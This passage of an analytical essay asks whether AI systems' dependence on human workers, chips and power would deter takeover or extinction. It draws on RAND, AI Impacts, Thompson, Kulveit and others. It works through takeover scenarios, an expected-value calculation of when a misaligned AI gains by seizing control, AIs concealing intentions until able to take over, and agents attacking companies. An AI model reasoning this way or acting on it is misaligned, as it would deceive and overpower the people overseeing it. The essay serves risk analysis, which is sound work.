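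Lee expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to find some such method, but says it could take decades. He points out that aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Cotra and Lee disagree about how fast systems much cleverer than any human would discover new technology, and current robot data can't settle that. A defender of premise 5 who relies on the slow growth of factories can only answer that nobody has shown this route would work, which is a reasonable ground for giving it a low probability but not for ignoring it.

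### One AI with a solar panel

Byrnes thinks even an AI with very little equipment could outlast humanity. He imagines that everyone dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip and has a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Whenever the robots find another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also repair one another and build more robots from scavenged parts.

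Byrnes thinks it would be a long time before an AI without people could run a chip industry, but that existing hardware would give it all the time it needed. Solar panels can last 30 years, and he believes GPUs can last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and clean. Ordinary houses contain chips, and data centres contain vastly more. The AI's factories could also be much simpler than human ones. For example, it could draw circuits with electron beams, a method too slow for commercial production, and compensate by filling huge warehouses with the machines.

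A critic replied that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without modern industry, because the power grid would collapse within days. Byrnes answered that he had given the AI a solar panel so that it wouldn't need a grid. The critic, who had missed this, agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chains, "albeit painfully and slowly". Elsewhere, the critic guessed that AIs cut off from human industry would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots, since they would have little computing power and the easiest resources would be gone.

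Whether an AI could do without people depends largely on how little hardware a capable AI needs. The server in the earlier sketch used eight chips and about 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day. A 400-watt solar panel in a sunny place produces about two kilowatt-hours a day, so this AI would need about 120 panels, plus batteries for the night. Two robots could perhaps assemble that, but they would need luck and intact equipment. An AI that needed thousands of chips would be much harder to keep running.

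The lifespan of each chip matters less if an AI can keep spares. AI Impacts' estimate of five to seven years is much shorter than Byrnes's decades, but an AI could run only a hundredth of the chips it found and store the rest. If stored chips didn't age, a supply that would have lasted six years would last 600. Some would decay in storage, but the AI would still have far longer than a few weeks to rebuild.

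The thought experiment weakens the claim that an AI would have to take over a complete modern economy to survive. But Byrnes gives the AI its robots and solar panel at the start, and he removes everyone who might have stopped it from getting them.

### Building in plain sight

Alexey Turchin argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that people would see an AI building conventional robotic industry and attack before it had finished. They could also destroy its electricity supply.

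In Turchin's scenario, an AI first takes over one country through a human figurehead. Robots then build more robots for around a year, and chip fabs are the hardest part. The new industry has to grow until it rivals the world economy, and foreign governments must not realise what it is for while it grows. Putting it underground would help hide it but rule out solar power. Turchin thinks microscopic machines would avoid most of these problems, but recognises that many people find them far-fetched.

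His figure of one year looks far too short by present standards. TSMC began building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and didn't start volume production there until late 2024, even with experienced staff and existing suppliers. Slower construction gives people more time to notice, which strengthens Turchin's case that an openly hostile AI would struggle to free itself this way.

But people attack a factory only if they think it is a threat. Companies announce new fabs, power plants and robot factories in press releases, and governments often subsidise them. If these sites could one day support AI without human help, foreign governments might see them all in satellite photographs and respond by building their own.

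### How dependence could end without a plot

No AI would have to replace its suppliers if their employers did it first, simply to save money or increase output.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a broader theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. The second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

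Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. Firms make coffee because people want it, and people can pay for it mostly because other firms need their work. If AI did the work, less of the income would go to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push firms toward AI even if their managers had doubts. A company that insisted on human oversight might lose to one that let AI make faster decisions. People would also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI might soon take over, and firms less reason to teach it. With fewer people able to do the job, firms would be more likely to switch to AI. In a fab, this could eventually reverse the dependence, with people relying on AI for tacit knowledge that their predecessors had.

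People might get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers who predicted trouble would seem wrong while wages were rising.

Governments also depend on people, for taxes, soldiers and labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged rulers to educate their populations and give them political rights, and that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to represent its citizens. Oil states are a partial test of this idea. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after following countries over a longer period. Norway has remained a strong democracy, but it was already one before it found oil.

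Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps on government payments or investment income, but have less and less say in the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Neither requires an AI to want power, though either would make power easier to gain for an AI that did want it.

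Kulveit and colleagues therefore agree with defenders of the argument from dependence that being needed protects people, and they are alarmed because that protection may not last.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one assume that people would let them happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another but, in his view, none in which the losses provoke enough resistance to slow or reverse them. He expects people to organise, form political coalitions and sometimes reject AI because they feel others are forcing it on them. They might react long before AI does what they expect it to do. He thinks the result could include major conflicts, and that countries could go in very different directions.

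American dockworkers have shown how such resistance can work. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, partly over automation. The contract they ratified in 2025 bars fully automated machinery until it expires in 2030. They won because shipping companies still needed their labor and couldn't easily send the cargo elsewhere. If they had waited until robots could unload the ships, a strike would have given them no leverage.

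Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička by arguing that companies could spend more on influencing politics and public opinion as they grew richer from AI, and that countries that refused to automate might fall behind those that didn't. But they haven't shown that the companies would always win, and Jedlička hasn't shown that their opponents would. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, without making it likely that people would keep the jobs that give them leverage over AI. Campaigners usually want to protect wages, safety or privacy, and they could protect all three while machines took over the power plants and fabs.

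One could also object that AI systems could warn people that they were losing influence and help them keep it. This would require systems that served their users faithfully, and users who acted on the warnings even when it cost them money. For example, if an AI advised a manager to keep 200 technicians she didn't otherwise need, so that people could still go on strike if they ever had to, she would have to justify the expense to her shareholders.

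## What dependence rules out, from limited damage to extinction

Even if the manager keeps her 200 technicians, other firms do the same, and AI systems go on needing people for decades, an AI could still do any harm that left its own supplies intact.

People often fail to distinguish between very different harms. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people who estimate the chance of "doom" from AI mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. An AI's dependence on humans protects people from some of these outcomes much better than from others.

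| Outcome | Effect on the AI's own supplies | Protection from dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited damage, such as a hacked company | None | Only the threat of a cut-off afterwards |
| Mass catastrophe, with millions or billions of deaths | Anything from none to total, depending on who dies | Partial and uneven |
| Takeover with people kept alive | None, as long as people keep working | Suppliers could still refuse to work |
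| Extinction | Everything that needs human labour stops | Strong, while the AI needs people and cares about its future |

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the first row. OpenAI's agents ran entirely on human-run data centres, but breaking into another company didn't affect the electricity supply, so their dependence gave them no reason to hold back. The risk of being switched off might have deterred them, but only if they had expected somebody to notice and had cared about the result.

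### Catastrophes that leave the power on

An AI's dependence on humans mainly protects the people whose work it needs. A catastrophe could kill millions of other people without stopping the AI. A famine in a country that made no chips and hosted no data centres would hardly affect it, while a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would badly disrupt its supply of chips.

If Cotra is right that tens of millions of people sustain the world's AI systems, they make up a tiny share of humanity (thirty million would be less than 0.4%). An AI couldn't do without everyone else, because engineers need farmers and doctors, but a very large number of people could die before it ran out of essential workers.

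A pandemic would hit power-plant crews about as hard as everyone else unless somebody protected them. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had some of its control-room staff live on site in trailers so they wouldn't catch Covid-19 at home. Precautions like this, which keep hospitals running, would also keep an AI running.

### Killing everyone as suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice warning about superintelligent AI, wrote that losing a conflict with such a system would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that making people lose isn't enough for an AI to win. If everyone died today, the AI would lose too, because it couldn't yet support itself.

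Even an AI that had worked out how to run the whole supply chain would be taking a risk by relying on untested skills. AI Impacts adds that robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, because the AI would still have to learn the work.

The AI could practise first, but people might notice. AI Impacts points out that people might even ask the AI for a demonstration, such as designing von Neumann probes, hypothetical spacecraft that would build copies of themselves. It calls this request obviously dangerous. More ordinary requests could also give the AI practice. In chip factories like the ones Samsung is planning, an AI might get much of its practice openly, paid for by its employer.

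One reader of the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but complained that the post never considered how the AI might solve this problem and so missed obvious partial solutions. For instance, the AI could run on existing chips while it rebuilt, as in Byrnes's thought experiment. Fuel stocks would also last longer once homes and factories stopped using electricity.

An AI that could get through the first few days without the public grid would be taking a much smaller risk, so the suicide argument can weaken well before an AI is fully self-sufficient.

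### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

An AI that wanted to kill everyone might be unable to. RAND examined this in a 2025 study led by Michael Vermeer, who also assessed ways of stopping a rogue AI that had spread worldwide. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would want to kill everyone and examined only whether it could.

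Causing extinction would require killing nearly everyone, because a few thousand survivors might eventually repopulate the world. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team looked at three methods.

- Nuclear war: even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland.
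- Pathogens: a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. RAND couldn't rule this out.
- Greenhouse gases: some industrial chemicals trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes could make the Earth uninhabitable.

RAND considered the third method a true extinction threat, but The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide the purpose from everyone involved.

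The team concluded that to cause extinction by any of these methods, an AI would need the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to survive without human maintainers.

To kill the last survivors of an attack, an AI would have to keep running without human maintainers. The Sociable quotes RAND as saying that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop before it could reach the survivors. Dependence could therefore prevent human extinction even if the AI was willing to be shut down, but only after many people, possibly billions, had died.

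An interrupted attack might also lead to extinction later. RAND notes that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. It also thinks combining methods would increase the danger, since a disease wouldn't have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons hit the places where survivors had gathered.

RAND's study is good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but it covers only methods that people already know about. A superintelligent AI might find others, and three researchers' failure to think of one is weak evidence about what it could find. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody could ever rule out a method that nobody has described. This makes it hard to be very confident in either a low or a high estimate of the risk.

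According to Scientific American, none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophic risk from AI doesn't require hostility or an intention to harm humanity. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the paper also counts the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent human disempowerment as catastrophes. Careless companies could plausibly cause a collapse without anyone wanting it, but extinction would take a deliberate effort to find and kill even the most isolated people.

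### Taking control first

RAND's scenarios begin in a world that people still run, so the AI has to kill everyone before they can stop it. An AI that had already taken over would have a much easier task. Its need for people would delay extinction but not prevent it, because it could make them work until machines were ready to replace them and then kill them by any method, over centuries if necessary.

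Taking control also requires far fewer deaths than extinction. On 14 May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. The Dutch commander agreed to surrender the same day, after the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht as well. The bombing was not his only reason, since his army had been losing for five days. The Germans gained a country whose people could still work for them.

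A dependent AI that took over would still be vulnerable to its workers, who might later find the courage to resist. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans brought in their own crews to run military trains and punished the strike by blocking food shipments to the western Netherlands for several weeks. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter.

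An AI without robots would have no crews to replace striking railway workers, so a strike could hurt it far more than it hurt the Germans. But if it controlled food distribution, it could punish strikers by withholding food, as the Germans did. Until the AI had machines to replace people, its dependence on them would give them a chance to end a takeover, though doing so might cause terrible suffering.

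### AIs that suicide would not deter

The suicide argument assumes that the AI wants to survive, or at least wants something that requires its survival. People don't always want to survive. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately flew it into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. His life depended on the plane as much as his passengers' did. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI could likewise commit a form of murder-suicide.

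It answers that an AI without long-term aims would also have less reason to kill everyone, because it would gain little from controlling the world's resources. This makes planned extermination less likely, but it is less reassuring about harm an AI causes incidentally. An AI that cared only about finishing a task today might damage a power grid to do so.

Self-preservation also comes in degrees. Many people who want to live still smoke. Similarly, a weak wish to survive could be enough to make an AI resist people but not enough to make it protect the people it depends on. It might avoid an obvious shutdown command when this was easy, yet never work out that its plan would kill the people who maintained its cooling pumps.

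Some researchers want to give AI systems only short-term aims, so they have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that this could backfire, because an AI that ignored the future would have no reason to spare people for what they might produce later. The warning applies mainly to AIs strong enough to take what they want. For a weaker system that people can still switch off, short-term aims may be worth the risk.

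Another kind of AI might value its survival but overestimate its abilities. In AISI's tests, an agent attacked a real software project after wrongly concluding that this would bring it closer to its target. An AI could make a similar mistake about its ability to run a power grid. If 100 separately trained systems each had an independent 1% chance of overestimating themselves badly enough to attack, the chance that at least one would attack is about 63%. That system would eventually shut down for lack of electricity, but only after it had attacked.

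Axios describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. The argument from dependence applies only to the second. Dependence offers no protection against a terrorist who uses an obedient AI to help make a biological weapon, because the terrorist decides whether to release the weapon and may be willing to die. An AI that wanted to survive might refuse to help with an attack that endangered its suppliers, but an attack on one city wouldn't endanger them, and the attacker could look for a more obedient model.

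### Acting now or waiting

The prospect of dying along with the humans it depends on would deter an AI less if it had no long and secure existence to lose. Many AI systems could not expect such an existence, because developers often replace a model within months and may retrain it to want different things.

Suppose an AI has an ambitious goal that people don't share. It thinks it has a 10% chance of achieving the goal if it behaves well and waits, because its developer will probably retrain or replace it first. It thinks it has a 15% chance if it tries to seize control now, because it still needs people and they will probably stop it. If it cares only about its goal, it should try to seize control now, even though it expects to fail, because waiting is less likely to work. These figures are invented, but the same comparison applies to any others.

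People could deter the AI by making an attempt less likely to succeed. If better monitoring reduced its chance of success from 15% to 5%, waiting would become the better choice. Threatening to switch it off wouldn't help, because the 15% already accounts for the chance that people will do so, and for the AI, being switched off is no worse than being replaced by a model with other aims.

People could also make waiting more attractive. Suppose they offered a settlement that the AI would receive if it waited but never achieved its goal, and the AI valued this settlement at a fraction v of complete success. Waiting would then be worth 0.10 + 0.90 × v, compared with 0.15 for acting. The AI should wait if v is more than about 0.056, so a settlement worth 6% of complete success would be enough.

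The AI would have to believe people would keep their promise. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This might reassure a model that valued its own existence, but it would mean little to one that wanted something done in the world, since weights in storage can't do anything. An AI with an all-or-nothing goal would set v to zero whatever people offered.

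Waiting also becomes less attractive when a rival is catching up. Japan's leaders had a reason to attack in 1941 because their oil was running down. An AI could have a similar reason not to wait if it learned that another company was about to release a stronger system, even if nobody was threatening its supplies.

### The case for peace

Many AIs might conclude that they would do better by cooperating with people, since they could get electricity, repairs and new chips by doing useful work instead of fighting for them. Thompson develops this idea further than most. He assumes that a superintelligent AI cares nothing for people, wants their resources and is much stronger than they are, and asks when it would still do better by not taking everything. His example is an AI that wants zinc and has to get it from the people who produce it.

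If people can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI trades instead. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to a rival that takes less, so each AI has a reason to limit what it takes. Even an AI with no rivals has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in its subjects' output. If it takes everything this year, people will have little reason or ability to produce next year.

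Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an AI could seize zinc worth 100 now, but would then get only 10 a year because people had stopped producing much. If it taxed them instead, it would get 30 every year. If the AI values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the two plans are worth:

- Seizing everything: 100 + (0.9 × 10)/(1 − 0.9) = 190
- Taxing: 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300

The AI taxes as long as it values next year's income at more than about 78% of this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because developers can back it up and it has no natural lifespan.

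Even an AI that could seize goods only once might end up paying for them. People would produce only enough to live on, so that there was nothing extra to seize, and the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more. Thompson takes this case from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson says the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and that the AI ignores the future. His result is most useful against the claim that a powerful AI with alien aims would necessarily kill everyone, but it is much less reassuring about takeover. He notes that enslavement fits the same model, since a patient owner would leave people with enough to stay productive. In Saint-Domingue even that protection failed, because planters could buy new captives.

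Grace uses ants to argue that trade is possible. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, less than a human cleaner would charge, if people could explain the job to them. People and AIs can explain jobs to each other, so a huge difference in intelligence needn't prevent a deal.

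Even a creature with no useful skills has something to offer if it can understand a request. Ants that left a kitchen when asked would save its owners the trouble of killing them, and people might similarly agree to move away from land that an AI wanted. But Grace also thinks ants have an advantage over people, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AIs may eventually do everything that people can. She still expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while.

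Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether dependence would make AIs kinder over time. In their mathematical model, this can happen without any AI reasoning about its interests. AI systems form families that share the same weights and equipment, so one failure can hit every copy at once. People then help some of the systems recover. Helping people uses resources an AI could have used to make more copies, but if people prefer to rescue the systems that helped them, helpful systems are more likely to recover. As a result, families that are partly helpful can outgrow those that never help.

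An AI's dependence on people gives it a reason to help them only if they can tell which systems have helped and decide which to rescue on that basis. If they rescue every AI, selfish ones get the same protection without helping.

Punishment doesn't fully solve this problem, as Lo and Zhao show with an example. Real helpfulness reduces an AI family's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and getting out of human control by 20%. People misjudge a tenth of the systems they check, and they stop those that fail from making some of their copies. If the penalty is less than about 12% of the copies, openly selfish families grow fastest. If it is more than about 56%, fakers grow fastest, because honest systems sometimes fail the check and fakers in this example never do. Honestly helpful families grow fastest only when the penalty is between those two levels.

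### How long the peace would last

When AIs in Lo and Zhao's model can't recover from failures by themselves, they never drive the human population to zero. As the human population shrinks, people can rescue fewer AIs, so each failure does more damage to the AI population and the pressure on people eases. In one simulation, the AIs were not helpful enough for people to prosper beside them. The human population declined, the AI population collapsed, the human population recovered, and then the AI population began to grow again.

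If people couldn't rescue any AIs, the next failure would wipe the AIs out. For example, if each AI generation had a 2% chance of a failure and there were 100 AI generations in one human generation, the chance of the AIs being wiped out in that time would be at least 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

This is probably the best formal support for the argument from dependence, but it assumes that AIs do harm gradually and in proportion to their numbers. A sudden pandemic doesn't fit the model, because it could kill most people before any shortage of repairs had an effect. The result also rules out only a decline to zero, so the population could still fall very low repeatedly.

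The protection can disappear once AIs are able to recover without people. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with AIs that could partly repair themselves. In 52% of the simulations, people reached a position within ten human generations from which they would keep growing. Much depended on luck. In one run, five early failures held the AIs back long enough for people to get ahead, while in another the AIs had only one early failure and people died out. The 52% comes from numbers chosen to illustrate the model, so it isn't a forecast.

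*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point about AIs that plan ahead. It accepts that people could strike a mutually beneficial deal with a useful AI that was too weak to overpower them. But if the AI's priority was to preserve itself, the deal would probably last only until it could take over, and until then it would have good reason to hide its intentions from people.

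Suppose, in the zinc example, that robots could now use people's mines to produce 40 a year for the AI. Seizing everything would then be worth 100 + (0.9 × 40)/(1 − 0.9) = 460, while taxing people would still be worth 300. The AI's patience protected people before, but now it makes things worse for them, because a patient AI gives more weight to the years in which it would be better off without them.

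Thompson's partial answer is that even an AI better than people at everything might leave zinc mining to them and save its processing power for harder problems. Economists call this comparative advantage. It can explain why people would still have something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that the price would cover their food. An AI could also use their land and energy to build cheap machines that mine zinc better.

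Horses lost their usefulness in this way. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but a tractor did the work more cheaply and needed no fuel when idle. Farmers weren't hostile to horses, but they stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter.

Unlike horses, people could build a second superintelligent AI with different aims that might threaten the first, and this could put them in greater danger than horses. An AI that no longer needed people could prevent this by killing them, or by taking away their chip factories and watching them closely. The threat of a rival therefore gives it a reason to take control, but not necessarily to exterminate anyone.

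An AI might also kill people without seeing them as a threat, by covering farmland with solar panels or heating the planet with its factories. A very powerful AI might have to give up little to leave people enough room to live, but it would have to care about them at least slightly to do so. Similarly, most of the horses still alive in America are kept because people enjoy riding them or having them around.
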